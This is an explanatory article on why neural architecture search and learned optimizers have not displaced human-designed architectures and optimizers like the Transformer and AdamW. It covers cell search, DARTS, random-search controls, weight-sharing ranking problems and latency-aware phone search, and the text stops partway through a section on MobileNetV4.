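# Why Neural Architecture Search and Learned Optimizers Have Not Displaced Human-Designed Ones

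## What is searched or learned, and why it was expected to win

Neural architecture search and learned optimizers are attempts to automate the design of machine-learning systems. In neural architecture search (NAS), an algorithm chooses the structure of a neural network by testing candidates from a defined set. A learned optimizer is a small neural network that adjusts the weights of another network during training, which is usually done with a formula written by people. Both fields grew quickly after 2016, and several of their founders expected automated designs to overtake human ones. As of late 2026, the leading language models whose designs are public are still variants of the Transformer, an architecture that Google researchers devised in 2017. Developers still train these models with human-designed optimizers and schedules.

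### What people choose before a training run

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations whose output depends on adjustable numbers called weights. Training begins with random weights. A program runs a batch of examples through the network, measures the error (the loss), and computes the gradient, which shows for each weight whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and how fast. The program then adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. People choose nearly everything else before training begins.

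The architecture is the network's layers, the operations in them and how they connect. In a Transformer, attention layers, which let each word draw information from other words, alternate with feed-forward layers, which process each word separately. The architecture also includes many smaller design choices. The dense model in *Curvature-Conditioned Multiscale Momentum with Sphere Constraints for LLM Pretraining* (2026) makes choices that are typical today. It uses rotary encoding to mark word order, a gated feed-forward layer called SwiGLU, and RMSNorm, a form of rescaling that takes little compute, before each block.

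The optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. The learning rate sets the overall size of those changes, and the learning-rate schedule sets how that rate changes over a run. *More Expressive Feedforward Layers* (2026) uses the two common schedules. One rises linearly to a peak and then follows a cosine curve down to a twentieth of the peak. The other, warmup-stable-decay, rises to the peak, stays there until 80% of the steps are done, and then falls linearly to zero.

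Data augmentation alters training examples at random, for instance by cropping or recolouring images, so that the network trains on more variety than the dataset holds. In Synced's *A Conversation With Quoc Le* (2018), Le, the Google researcher who started the modern wave of architecture search with Barret Zoph, named augmentation and architecture as the two parts hardest for experts to design.

Hyperparameters are settings that training does not change, such as the batch size, the peak learning rate or the number of layers. Strictly speaking, architecture search is a kind of hyperparameter search. But White, Safari and colleagues (2023) point out in *Neural Architecture Search* that most hyperparameters are independent numbers or options, while an architecture is a graph, and searching over graphs usually requires specialized methods.

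### The AdamW rule

The standard hand-designed optimizer is AdamW, which Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, derived from an earlier rule, Adam. Write $\theta_t$ for a weight after step $t$ and $g_t$ for its gradient at that step. AdamW keeps two running averages for every weight:

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2$$

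Both start at zero and so come out too small early in the run. Dividing them by $1-\beta_1^t$ and $1-\beta_2^t$ corrects this and gives $\hat m_t$ and $\hat v_t$. The weight then moves:

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta_t\left(\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon} + \lambda\,\theta_{t-1}\right)$$

Here $\eta_t$ is the scheduled learning rate at step $t$, $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant to prevent division by zero, and $\lambda$ is the weight decay. Each step moves a weight against its average recent gradient, divided by the typical size of that gradient, and also shrinks the weight slightly towards zero.

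The division largely removes the effect of a gradient's scale on the step size. If one weight has a steady gradient of 0.001 and another a steady gradient of 10, the fraction is close to one for both, so both move by about $\eta_t$ per step. If a weight's gradient keeps changing sign, $\hat m_t$ stays near zero while $\hat v_t$ does not, so the weight hardly moves.

The last term is what separates AdamW from Adam. Programmers had usually added weight decay to Adam as a penalty in the loss, which sent the penalty's gradient through the same division, so that weights with large gradients shrank less than the others. Loshchilov and Hutter took the decay out of the fraction. On image classification this cut test error by 15% in relative terms, and it made the best decay setting depend much less on the learning rate. They also found that a schedule helps even though Adam already adapts the step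 for each weight, with a cosine schedule clearly ahead of a fixed rate. (Their original formula applies the schedule, but not the base learning rate, to the decay. The form above is the one in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), which gives 0.1 as the typical $\lambda$ for language models.)

AdamW is a good example of hand design. Its designers noticed a flaw in a formula, moved one term, and tested the result. It now has a competitor in Muon, a newer optimizer that people also designed. One of the two recipes in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) trains the hidden weight matrices with Muon and uses AdamW for the embeddings, output layer and normalization weights.

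### Two nested loops

Every method of automated design wraps an outer loop around the usual inner loop that trains a network. The outer loop changes something about the design, measures how well the trained network does, and changes the design again. *Using Machine Learning to Explore Neural Network Architecture* (Le and Zoph, 2017) describes a version in which a controller network proposes an architecture, a program trains and tests it, and the score goes back to the controller. This cycle runs thousands of times. The paper estimates that a typical ten-layer network has about $10^{10}$ possible designs.

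For architectures, White and colleagues write the problem as

$$\min_{a \in A}\; L_{\text{val}}\big(w^*(a),\,a\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w^*(a) = \arg\min_{w}\, L_{\text{train}}(w,\,a)$$

The right-hand side is the inner loop, which finds the weights $w$ with the lowest loss on the training data for a given architecture $a$. The left-hand side is the outer loop, which looks for the architecture whose trained weights do best on validation data, examples held back from training.

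*Neural Architecture Search* (2018), a survey by Thomas Elsken and colleagues, splits such a method into three parts, and the same division applies to optimizers and augmentation. The search space is the set of designs the method can propose. The search strategy is the procedure for picking the next candidate, such as reinforcement learning or an evolutionary algorithm that mutates the best designs so far. The third part, evaluating candidates, uses most of the computation because evaluating a design accurately requires training it fully.

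People shape architecture search mainly by choosing the search space. White and colleagues explain that a small space with many hand-picked decisions makes a good design easy to find, while a large space of basic building blocks leaves room for something new but takes far longer to search. Most popular spaces took their building blocks from the best manual designs of the time. Searching them is partly automated and partly a refinement of human work, which matters when assigning credit for the result.

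Fully training every candidate takes a lot of compute, so almost everyone evaluates candidates on a proxy task that takes less, such as training a smaller model, using a smaller dataset or doing a shorter run. In *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition*, Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues (2017) searched for a building block on a small image dataset and moved it to a larger one, because searching directly on the larger one took too much compute. Weight sharing also reduces the compute needed. The program trains one large network whose parts serve as the weights of all the candidates, so no candidate has to be trained from scratch. Le told Synced that this sped up search by many orders of magnitude but made it more restricted.

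Human designers also test ideas on small proxy tasks. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), which presents a set of Portuguese language models, compared AdamW alone with AdamW plus Muon in a pilot on about 25 billion tokens (word pieces). The gradients were steadier with Muon, with a volatility of 0.077 against 0.191 for AdamW alone, and the full run used both optimizers. Automated design differs from manual design in how many candidates are tested on the proxy task and in who, or what, decides which ones are worth trying.

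With a learned optimizer, the outer loop changes the update rule. *VeLO* (Metz, Harrison and colleagues, 2022) replaces the fixed formula with a small neural network that takes in gradients and other statistics and outputs weight changes. The inner loop uses this network to train another model. The outer loop, called meta-training, adjusts the optimizer's own weights so that the models it trains end with a lower loss. Each complete training run serves as one training example, like a single labelled picture in ordinary learning. Meta-training on one task produces a very good optimizer for that task, but a single use rarely justifies the compute, so Metz and colleagues meta-trained one optimizer on a wide range of tasks. The compute is justified only if the optimizer also works on tasks, model sizes and run lengths outside that range, a property called meta-generalization.

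### Why researchers expected a takeover

Researchers expected search and learning to beat human design mainly by analogy with features, the measurements that a program extracts from raw input. Until about 2012, computer-vision researchers designed features by hand, such as detectors for edges and textures, and let a learning algorithm combine them. Then deep networks learned the features as well, and did better. *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent* (Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues, 2016) opens with the contrast between these learned features and the hand-designed algorithms still used to train the networks. *Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute* (2020) and *VeLO* open with the same contrast.

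Le's argument was more practical. He had watched colleagues design networks by keeping what worked, replacing the rest and testing again, sometimes through hundreds of architectures, and this trial and error seemed to him well suited to machine learning. He estimated that an algorithm without human intuition might need ten to a hundred times as many trials as an expert, which Google already had the computers to run. He had hoped to reach 80% of human performance. When the first search matched human designs, he concluded that further improvement would come from scale.

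In *The Bitter Lesson*, Rich Sutton (2019), a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued from four cases that search and learning eventually outperform built-in human knowledge. In 1997, a program using massive search beat the world chess champion, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. Go followed the same course 20 years later, with learning from self-play added. In speech recognition, statistical methods outperformed programs built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract, and in vision, learned networks replaced hand-made features. Sutton attributed this pattern to the falling price of computation. Built-in knowledge helps at first and then holds a system back, while search and learning keep improving as computation grows. He concluded that the search for good solutions "should be by our methods, not by us", and that researchers should build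 in only general methods for finding them.

All four cases in "The Bitter Lesson" concern knowledge of a subject, such as chess or phonetics, rather than the design of the learning system. Sutton's description of modern vision networks even includes convolution, which people built in. A Transformer trained with AdamW on a large body of text has very little built-in knowledge of grammar and can use as much computation as is available, so it fits the lesson quite well although people designed it. The lesson therefore makes it plausible that automated design will take over, but does not imply that it must.

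In *AI-GAs* (2019), Jeff Clune, then at Uber AI Labs and the University of Wyoming, proposed "AI-generating algorithms" that would learn architectures, learning algorithms and training environments. He listed attention mechanisms, optimizers such as Adam, and learning-rate schedules among the things such an algorithm might discover. Part of his evidence was that architecture search had just produced record results on two heavily studied image benchmarks. He expected search to replace the hand design of architectures "in the years and decades to come", and answered the objection about cost by noting that training deep networks had also seemed expensive in 2010. He thought manual design would probably give better systems in the near to middle term, as hand-made features had before 2012, and that learned designs would then overtake it. The crossover is the point at which a learned or searched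 component beats the hand-designed one at equal total cost, including the cost of the search.

In *Making AI work for everyone*, from May 2017, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, hoped that within three to five years automated design would let hundreds of thousands of developers create neural networks for their own needs. In November 2018, Le predicted that in a couple of years the best networks, at least in vision, "will be generated rather than manually designed". In 2023, White and colleagues called architecture search an inevitable next step and said it had already outpaced human designs on many tasks.

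### What would count as displacement

Forecasts like these are hard to check against published comparisons, since a new method nearly always wins in the paper that introduces it. A stricter test is whether the developers of leading models use a searched or learned component by default in place of its hand-designed counterpart. They can choose any published method, and a bad choice wastes an expensive training run. A formula that a search discovered and that people then copied into their recipes passes the test, but a sweep over learning rates does not, because it only sets a number inside a rule that somebody wrote. The test can miss a better method for some time, because habit and the cost of new software can delay its adoption.

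It also depends on knowing what the leading models contain. Closed laboratories do not publish their full designs, so public evidence comes mainly from open-weight models, whose trained weights anyone can download. The weights and the code that runs them reveal the architecture, but the optimizer and schedule are known only if the developer reports them. The best open-weight models perform close to the leading closed ones. By the measure in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), the best open-weight model on 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a publicly available closed model had reached 93 days earlier. Closed laboratories may have reached that score sooner in private, and might use searched components without disclosing it.

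The announcement of its predecessor, Kimi K3, is an example of such disclosure. In it, Kimi (2026), the model team of the Chinese company Moonshot AI, lists a new form of attention, a layer that uses 16 of 896 specialist sub-networks at a time, and a variant of Muon that treats each attention head separately. The announcement mentions no architecture search or learned optimizer. An early version of K3 wrote most of the team's optimized kernels, the low-level code that runs the model's operations on graphics chips, but this work was meant to speed up an existing design. Raschka (2026), in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, describes K3 as essentially a scaled-up version of a model the team had released the year before.

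Researchers have offered three main explanations for why searched and learned designs have mostly not overtaken human-designed ones. The first is the amount of computation a search needs. Every candidate needs some training before anyone can judge it, so a search may use more computation than the better design saves. The second is poor transfer across scale, in which a design that wins on a small proxy task loses its lead in larger models or longer runs. *Learned Optimizers that Scale and Generalize* (2017) reported this problem in the first learned optimizers. The third is benchmark overfitting, in which a search that tries thousands of candidates on one dataset settles on designs that suit the peculiarities of that dataset and its training recipe.

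## Cell search on small image benchmarks and the random-search controls

Modern architecture search began on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as cats and trucks. A network trains on it in hours, so a large laboratory could train thousands. Between 2016 and 2018, five methods reduced the computing time for a search on this dataset from thousands of GPU-days to a few or fewer (a GPU-day is one graphics processor running for one day). In 2019, other groups ran a thorough control by picking architectures at random from the same search space, and these did almost as well as the ones the search methods found.

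### From whole networks to cells

Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, used a recurrent network, which produces a sequence one item at a time, as the controller. For each layer it outputs probabilities for the filter height, the filter width and the number of filters. The program draws one value for each, and the draws together specify a network. It then trains that network for 50 epochs (passes through the training images) and measures its accuracy on 5,000 validation images. The reward $R$ is the cube of that accuracy. A rule called REINFORCE turns rewards into changes to the controller's weights $\theta$. Each network contributes

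$$g = (R-b)\sum_{t}\nabla_{\theta}\log p_{\theta}(a_t \mid a_1,\dots,a_{t-1})$$

and the program moves the weights along the average of $g$ over a batch of networks. Here $a_t$ is the $t$-th design choice in the network, $p_{\theta}$ is the probability that the controller gave to that choice after the earlier ones, and $b$ is a running average of past rewards. If a network beats the average, the update makes every choice that went into it more likely. If it falls short, they all become less likely. Good and bad choices within one network get the same credit, which is one reason the method needs so many samples.

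Zoph and Le's search trained 12,800 networks on 800 GPUs. Zoph and colleagues report that it took 28 days, or 22,400 GPU-days, while White and colleagues report two weeks. The best network had a test error of 4.47% after a small grid search over learning rate, weight decay and other training settings. Zoph and Le then added 40 filters to every layer by hand, which lowered the error to 3.65%. DenseNet, a human-designed network, had an error of 3.74%, and a later version had 3.46%.

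In the 2017 follow-up, Zoph and colleagues made the problem much smaller by fixing the overall network by hand as a stack of repeated modules called cells, so the controller designed only the cells. A normal cell preserves the height and width of its input, and a reduction cell halves them. The controller builds a cell in five blocks. In each block it picks two earlier outputs, an operation to apply to each, and a way to combine the results. The 13 operations were the ones most common in published networks: convolutions of various shapes (small filters slid across the image), pooling (taking the maximum or average of each neighbourhood) and the identity, which passes its input unchanged.

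This search ran on 500 GPUs for four days, or 2,000 GPU-days. A cell does not depend on image size or network depth, so the team could stack more copies for ImageNet, a set of 1.2 million larger photographs in 1,000 classes. The resulting network, NASNet-A, classified 82.7% of the test images correctly. It matched the accuracy of SENet, the best hand-designed network at the time, and used 23.8 billion multiply-add operations per image, compared with SENet's 42.3 billion.

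Real, Aggarwal and colleagues (2018), in *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*, kept the NASNet space and replaced the controller with evolution. Their program maintains a population of 100 trained networks. In each cycle it draws 25 at random, copies the architecture of the most accurate one, changes one connection or operation in the copy, trains the copy and adds it to the population. Then it removes the oldest network. Standard evolution removes the worst network, so one that scored well by luck can stay for the whole experiment and produce many descendants. When networks are removed by age, an architecture survives only if it scores well again each time a descendant inherits it and trains from scratch. The search trained 20,000 networks on 450 GPUs in about seven days, or 3,150 GPU-days. The resulting network, AmoebaNet-A, had a CIFAR-10 error of 3.34%, and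 a greatly enlarged version set an ImageNet accuracy record of 83.9%.

### Weight sharing and DARTS

Both searches trained every candidate separately and then discarded its weights. Pham, Guan and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing*, shared weights among candidates instead. Their method, ENAS, uses one large graph that contains every operation at every position, each with its own weights, so that any candidate is a path through the graph. ENAS alternates between training the shared weights and training the controller. It first goes through the training images, updating the shared weights with a newly sampled candidate for each batch. It then freezes those weights and trains the controller with REINFORCE, using validation accuracy as the reward. At the end, it samples several candidates, scores each on a single batch of validation images, and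 trains only the best from scratch. The search took 0.45 days on one GPU.

Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2018), in *DARTS*, removed the controller as well. In their cells an edge carries data from one node to another. During the search each edge applies all its candidate operations at once and adds up the results:

$$\bar{o}(x) = \sum_{o \in \mathcal{O}} \frac{\exp(\alpha_o)}{\sum_{o' \in \mathcal{O}} \exp(\alpha_{o'})}\; o(x)$$

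The fraction, called a softmax, turns the numbers $\alpha_o$ into positive weights that sum to one. The $\alpha$ values are continuous, so gradient descent can adjust them as it does the network's weights $w$. The search minimizes $L_{\text{val}}(w^*(\alpha),\alpha)$, where $w^*(\alpha)$ are the weights with the lowest $L_{\text{train}}(w,\alpha)$. This is the general two-level problem of architecture search, with $\alpha$ in place of the discrete architecture $a$.

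One half of the training images serves for $L_{\text{train}}$ and the other half for $L_{\text{val}}$. Computing $w^*(\alpha)$ exactly would mean training the network to the end after every change to $\alpha$, so DARTS takes a single training step of size $\xi$ and uses the gradient

$$\nabla_\alpha L_{\text{val}}\big(w - \xi \nabla_w L_{\text{train}}(w,\alpha),\, \alpha\big)$$

Setting $\xi$ to zero saves computation but raised the CIFAR-10 error from 2.76% to 3.00%. Separating the two levels matters more. When Liu and colleagues alternately fitted $\alpha$ and $w$ on the same full set of images, the best cell had an error of 4.16%, worse than their random baseline. They suspected that $\alpha$ had overfitted the training data.

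After the search, DARTS reduces each mixture to its strongest operation and keeps the two strongest edges into each node. The final network starts again from random weights. A small invented example shows what this reduction can lose. Suppose an edge has three candidate operations, a convolution, max pooling and the identity, with $\alpha$ values of 2.08, 1.95 and 1.61. The softmax gives them weights of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. For some input the three operations output 2.0, 0.4 and 0.24, and the rest of the network works best if the edge delivers 1.0. The mixture delivers

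$$0.40 \times 2.0 + 0.35 \times 0.4 + 0.25 \times 0.24 = 1.0$$

which is exactly right. DARTS then keeps the convolution, which has the largest weight and delivers 2.0. Pooling alone, at 0.4, would have been closer. Retraining repairs some of the damage, because the convolution can learn new filters. But the $\alpha$ values measured how much each operation helped as part of a mixture, and the final network has no mixtures in it. Liu and colleagues acknowledged this discrepancy and suggested sharpening the softmax gradually during the search.

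The table compares the five methods. Cutout is a data augmentation technique that blanks out a random square of each training image. A dash means the papers give no figure.

| Method | Search strategy | Search cost (GPU-days) | CIFAR-10 error | CIFAR-10 error with cutout | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoph and Le | Reinforcement learning, whole network | 11,200–22,400 | 3.65% | – | – |
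| NASNet-A | Reinforcement learning, cells | 2,000 | 3.41% | 2.65% | 82.7% |
| AmoebaNet-A | Evolution, cells | 3,150 | 3.34% | 3.12% (retrained by Liu and colleagues) | 83.9% (enlarged) |
| ENAS | Reinforcement learning, shared weights | 0.45 | 3.54% | 2.89% | – |
| DARTS | Gradient descent, shared weights | 4 | – | 2.76% | 73.3% (phone-sized network) |

### Random search as a control

These papers compared their methods with random choice, though some of the baselines were weak. Pham and colleagues drew only one random pair of cells, which had an error of 6.77%, while ENAS had 3.54%. Liu and colleagues drew 24 random architectures, trained each briefly, and then fully trained the best one. Its error was 3.29%, which they called competitive and attributed to the design of the search space.

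*Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search* (2019) distinguishes random sampling, which draws one architecture and returns it, from random search, which draws many, evaluates them and returns the best. The sampling control shows how good a typical architecture in the space is, while comparison with random search shows whether a more sophisticated strategy improves on trying many candidates.

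Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, gave random search about as much computation as DARTS, with the same search space and final training. One version used early stopping, training many random cells briefly and continuing only with the promising ones. It evaluated more than 700 architectures in 9 GPU-days, and the one it selected had an average error of 3.03% over ten training runs. Another version trained a network with shared weights by updating a random candidate at each step, used those weights to score thousands of random candidates, and retrained the best. It reached an error of 2.85% in 9.7 GPU-days. Their own run of DARTS reached 2.78% in 10 GPU-days, with a standard deviation of 0.12 across training runs.

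The 2.85% error slightly overstates how well random search performed. Li and Talwalkar tried five settings for the shared network to reach it, and the average over six independent runs of the whole procedure was 2.92%. DARTS therefore probably keeps a lead of about a tenth of a percentage point. On Penn Treebank, a small text benchmark, random search with weight sharing beat DARTS in one run and lost to it in another. Li and Talwalkar also checked 12 search papers from three leading conferences and could reproduce none exactly, because each lacked some of the code, random seeds or tuning records.

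*Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search* (Yu, Sciuto and colleagues, 2019) compared the architectures returned by leading search algorithms with randomly selected ones. On average, the algorithms performed about as well as random selection. *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard* (2019) reached the same conclusion across eight methods and five image datasets, and attributed most of the recent gains in accuracy to manual improvements in training. It also found that the hand-designed overall structure mattered more than the operations the search selected, and that the random seed alone had a considerable effect on how architectures ranked.

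Wan, Ru and colleagues (2022) found in *On Redundancy and Diversity in Cell-based Neural Architecture Search* that large parts of a cell could be changed with little effect on accuracy. Searching separately for a reduction cell added complexity for almost no benefit. The parts that mattered followed a few simple patterns, and random cells constrained to include those patterns matched or beat the best searched cells.

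Outside the standard benchmarks, *Neural Architecture Search in operational context* (2021) used DARTS to design cells for labelling satellite and aerial images, and cells with randomly drawn operations again performed about as well. *Pitfalls in Machine Learning Research* (2020) concluded that architecture search "by and large does not work". Its main evidence was a study in which networks wired by random graph generators matched the state of the art. More than 75% of the papers counted in *Pitfalls* had cited that study as evidence that search works.

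### What the training recipe contributed

The published errors reflect both the architecture and the recipe used to train it. Cutout alone lowered NASNet-A's error from 3.41% to 2.65% and ENAS's from 3.54% to 2.89%. Those drops are larger than the 0.53 points between DARTS and its original random baseline, and about ten times the 0.07 points between DARTS and Li and Talwalkar's best random search. Besides cutout, the DARTS recipe trained the final network for 600 epochs, dropped random paths through the cell, and used an additional output partway up the network. NASNet-A with cutout had an error of 2.65% in the original paper, but 2.83% when Liu and colleagues retrained the same cell in their own code.

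A fair comparison between a searched architecture and a human-designed one requires similar model sizes and similar augmentation. The results that Zoph and colleagues list allow three such comparisons, all with Shake-Shake, a hand-designed family of networks. With about 27 million weights and cutout, NASNet-A had an error of 2.40% and Shake-Shake 2.56%. At the same size without cutout, Shake-Shake did better, with 2.86% against 2.97% for NASNet-A. With about 3 million weights and no cutout, NASNet-A had 3.41% and Shake-Shake 3.55%. Even NASNet-A's two leads, of roughly 0.15 points each, may come partly from training, because the team had developed a new way of dropping paths specifically for NASNet and reported that it helped significantly.

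The evidence for the architecture is stronger on ImageNet. Real and colleagues estimated that the path-dropping method added only 0.3 points there, and both NASNet-A and the standard AmoebaNet-A matched SENet's accuracy with little more than half the arithmetic. But AmoebaNet reached only 82.8% at its standard size, and its record of 83.9% came from enlarging it by hand to 469 million weights.

The searches of 2017 and 2018 found good architectures that were about as accurate as the best manual ones of the time and, on ImageNet, needed noticeably less compute to run. The random-search controls undermine the narrower claim that the search strategy was responsible. People had already chosen proven operations, a proven overall layout and a strong training recipe, and most candidates within those limits were good.

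### Why shared weights misrank candidates

Weight sharing reduced the compute needed for architecture search but made the scores less reliable. When a candidate is trained separately, all its weights are fitted to it alone. In a shared network, many candidates use the same filter, but they give it different inputs and use its output differently. The filter's weights end up as a compromise that suits some candidates better than others. *Understanding Neural Architecture Search Techniques* (2019) points out that sharing therefore prevents any single architecture from reaching its best performance, and that the procedure isn't guaranteed to converge. A candidate's score depends on how well it works with the shared weights as well as how good it would be if trained alone.

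Researchers usually measure the damage with Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings of the same candidates. Tau is the share of pairs that are in the same order in both rankings, minus the share that are in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones, and −1 for reversed ones. At a tau of 0.5, a quarter of all pairs are in opposite orders.

*Fitting the Search Space of Weight-sharing NAS with Graph Convolutional Networks* (2020) tested whether a shared network ranks architectures consistently. The experiment trained one for 150 epochs in a space of 46,656 architectures and used it to rank 10,000 of them. It then trained the network for twelve more steps, about a tenth of an epoch, and ranked the same 10,000 again. The tau between the two rankings was 0.547, which means that nearly a quarter of the pairs changed order.

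Agreement with the true ranking, which comes from training each candidate separately, is no better. *Deeper Insights into Weight Sharing in Neural Architecture Search* (2020) found a real correlation, but it seemed to have an upper limit, and there were large differences between repeated runs. The candidate ranked first using shared weights was between 15th and 19th in the true ranking. *Neural Architecture Search with Random Labels* (2021) trained shared networks on images with randomly assigned labels and ranked candidates by the angle through which their weights turned during training. The tau between this ranking and the true one was around 0.5, higher than when candidates were ranked by validation accuracy in a shared network trained on the correct labels.

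Training each network separately helps if the training lasts long enough. *Template-Based Automatic Search of Compact Semantic Segmentation Architectures* (2019) trained 40 networks individually, first briefly and then for longer. The Spearman rank correlation between the short and long runs (1 is perfect agreement) was 0.73 for architectures from a trained controller and 0.90 for random ones. In Li and Talwalkar's rerun of DARTS, however, the cell that ranked first of four after 100 epochs ranked last after 600. The four cells' errors spanned 0.87 points at 100 epochs and only 0.28 at 600. Zoph and colleagues reported that reinforcement learning beat random search by more than one percentage point, but they trained those networks for just 20 epochs, and the gap might also have shrunk with longer training.

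A search method can rank cells poorly and still get good final results because the candidates perform so similarly. In the DARTS space, picking the wrong cell usually lowers accuracy by a few tenths of a point, so even perfect ranking would not gain much more than that.

### Benchmarks with the answers already computed

By 2019 it was clear that published methods were nearly impossible to compare because they used different search spaces, training recipes and seeds. Tabular benchmarks were the main remedy. For NAS-Bench-101, researchers trained all of the roughly 423,000 architectures in a small cell space on CIFAR-10 and published the results as a table. A search program can look up a candidate's accuracy instead of training it, so anyone can repeat an experiment hundreds of times on a laptop. Every method searches the same candidates, trained the same way, and the best architecture in the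 space is known.

The best architecture in NAS-Bench-101 is known, so the gain from a perfect search can be measured. *Neural Predictor for Neural Architecture Search* (2019) found that random search over 2,000 architectures in the benchmark reached an average test accuracy of 93.66%, with a standard deviation of 0.25 points between runs. The best architecture reaches 94.18%. The paper calls this a large margin for improvement. It is large for comparing algorithms, but in practice an ideal search strategy could add only about half a percentage point to random search in this space.

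The lookup tables did not solve the problems with the search spaces. Training every candidate is possible only if the space is small, the networks are small and the images are easy, and *Accelerating Multi-Objective Neural Architecture Search by Random-Weight Evaluation* (2021) calls most of these spaces toys built for convenience. It makes an exception for NAS-Bench-301, which covers the full DARTS space of about $10^{18}$ architectures by predicting their accuracies from a sample of trained ones. A lookup table also uses a single training recipe, so it cannot show whether the architectures would rank the same under a better one. Finding the best cell in the table also does not show that the cell is worth using on a larger problem.

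### The case for search, and its position in 2026

White and colleagues, who argued in 2023 that search had already surpassed human designs on many tasks, accept that random search is strong in carefully engineered spaces, where a large fraction of the candidates are good. They argue that it does badly in larger and more varied spaces, where better strategies help. On this view, the 2019 controls mostly show that researchers had restricted their search spaces too heavily to good candidates.

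Architecture search has outperformed random sampling in some experiments. Real and colleagues ran evolution, reinforcement learning and random search five times each, with identical training code and 20,000 networks per run. After full training, the evolved networks were more accurate than the random ones. In *NAS-FAS* (2020), which searched for networks that detect photographs and masks held up to a face-recognition camera, a variant of DARTS beat random sampling in all four search spaces. Searched networks also did well on tasks other than the one used for the search. An object detector that used NASNet-A as its image-recognition component raised the best published score on a standard test from 39.1 to 43.1.

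These results show that a search strategy can help, using anywhere from a few GPU-days to thousands. They are weaker evidence about how search compares with hand design. Real and colleagues compared strategies with one another, and *NAS-FAS* compared its method with single random draws rather than with a random search. The object detection result showed that a good network helped, but not how much of the network's quality came from the controller. The claim about many tasks was fair for image benchmarks around 2018, when searched networks held several records. But the margins over hand-designed networks of similar size were small and inconsistent, and human designers could copy whatever worked.

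Researchers still study these methods. *Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search*, a survey from June 2026, presents DARTS as the answer to the cost of testing discrete architectures, and notes that most methods of this type still search only for a cell to keep the search tractable. In practice, the idea lasted longest in networks that have to run quickly on phones, where the gain in efficiency justified the search. The cells themselves were arrangements of convolutions and pooling for image classifiers, and the leading language models do not use them.

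## Architecture search for phones and edge devices

Architecture search has come closest to displacing hand design in image networks for phones and other edge devices, which run a model on their own chip instead of sending data to a server. Google has built searched networks for several generations of its Pixel phones. Phones suit search unusually well. A program can time a network on the real chip within seconds, even before training it, because speed does not depend on the weights' values. Phone networks are small enough to search at the size users will run. And there are many kinds of chip, so one search can serve many devices.

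### A reward that includes latency

In *MnasNet* (2018), a Google team added latency, the time a network takes to process one image, to the search objective. The team kept the controller from NASNet but gave it a new reward for each candidate $m$:

$$R(m) = \text{ACC}(m) \times \left[\frac{\text{LAT}(m)}{T}\right]^{w}$$

ACC is the candidate's accuracy, LAT is its latency, $T$ is the target latency, and $w$ is a negative number that sets the penalty for slowness. The team had observed that doubling the latency usually raises accuracy by about 5% in relative terms. Two networks that differ in this way should earn the same reward, so $1.05 \times 2^{w} = 1$, which gives $w \approx -0.07$.

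Two networks from the finished search show how this works. MnasNet-A1 has an accuracy of 75.2% and a latency of 78 ms, while MnasNet-A3 has 76.7% and 103 ms. With a target of 75 ms, their rewards are

$$R(\text{A1}) = 0.752 \times \left(\tfrac{78}{75}\right)^{-0.07} = 0.752 \times 0.997 = 0.750$$

$$R(\text{A3}) = 0.767 \times \left(\tfrac{103}{75}\right)^{-0.07} = 0.767 \times 0.978 = 0.750$$

The extra 1.5 points of accuracy exactly offset the extra 25 ms. The phone-sized NASNet-A, with 74.0% accuracy and 183 ms latency, would get a reward of only 0.695, less than the 0.720 of MobileNetV2, a hand-designed network with 72.0% and 75 ms. These figures use final accuracies. The search used accuracy after five epochs, so the actual rewards were lower. Because the same exponent applies above and below the target latency $T$, changing $T$ multiplies every reward by the same factor and leaves their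 ranking unchanged. The team preferred this soft penalty to a hard limit because a single search then yields several good trade-offs between accuracy and latency.

People took the network's outline, a series of blocks that each repeat one layer, from MobileNetV2. For each block, the search chose the type of convolution, the filter size and the skip connection. It could also add or remove a layer, make the layers 25% wider or narrower, and include squeeze-and-excitation, a small human-designed branch that rescales a layer's outputs. The search tried about 8,000 networks, which took 4.5 days on 64 of Google's TPU chips, or 288 TPU-days. Every candidate was trained on ImageNet because CIFAR-10 had proved a poor proxy. A network found on small images usually has to be enlarged to handle large ones, which changes its latency.

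MnasNet-A1 beat MobileNetV2 by 3.2 percentage points in accuracy at nearly the same latency. Without squeeze-and-excitation in the search space, the search found a model with 74.5% accuracy at 77 ms, so about 0.7 points of the lead came from that component.

### Measuring and predicting latency

MnasNet timed every candidate on one processor core of a Pixel 1 phone. Counting multiply-add operations is easier but can be a misleading guide to speed. The first MobileNet needs 575 million operations and took 113 ms, while NASNet-A needs 564 million and took 183 ms.

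Qin, Leichner and colleagues (2024), in *MobileNetV4*, explain such gaps with the roofline model. A chip calculates and moves data at the same time, so the slower of the two sets the time for each layer $i$:

$$\text{time} = \sum_i \max\left(\frac{\text{operations}_i}{\text{peak operations per second}},\; \frac{\text{bytes moved}_i}{\text{memory bandwidth}}\right)$$

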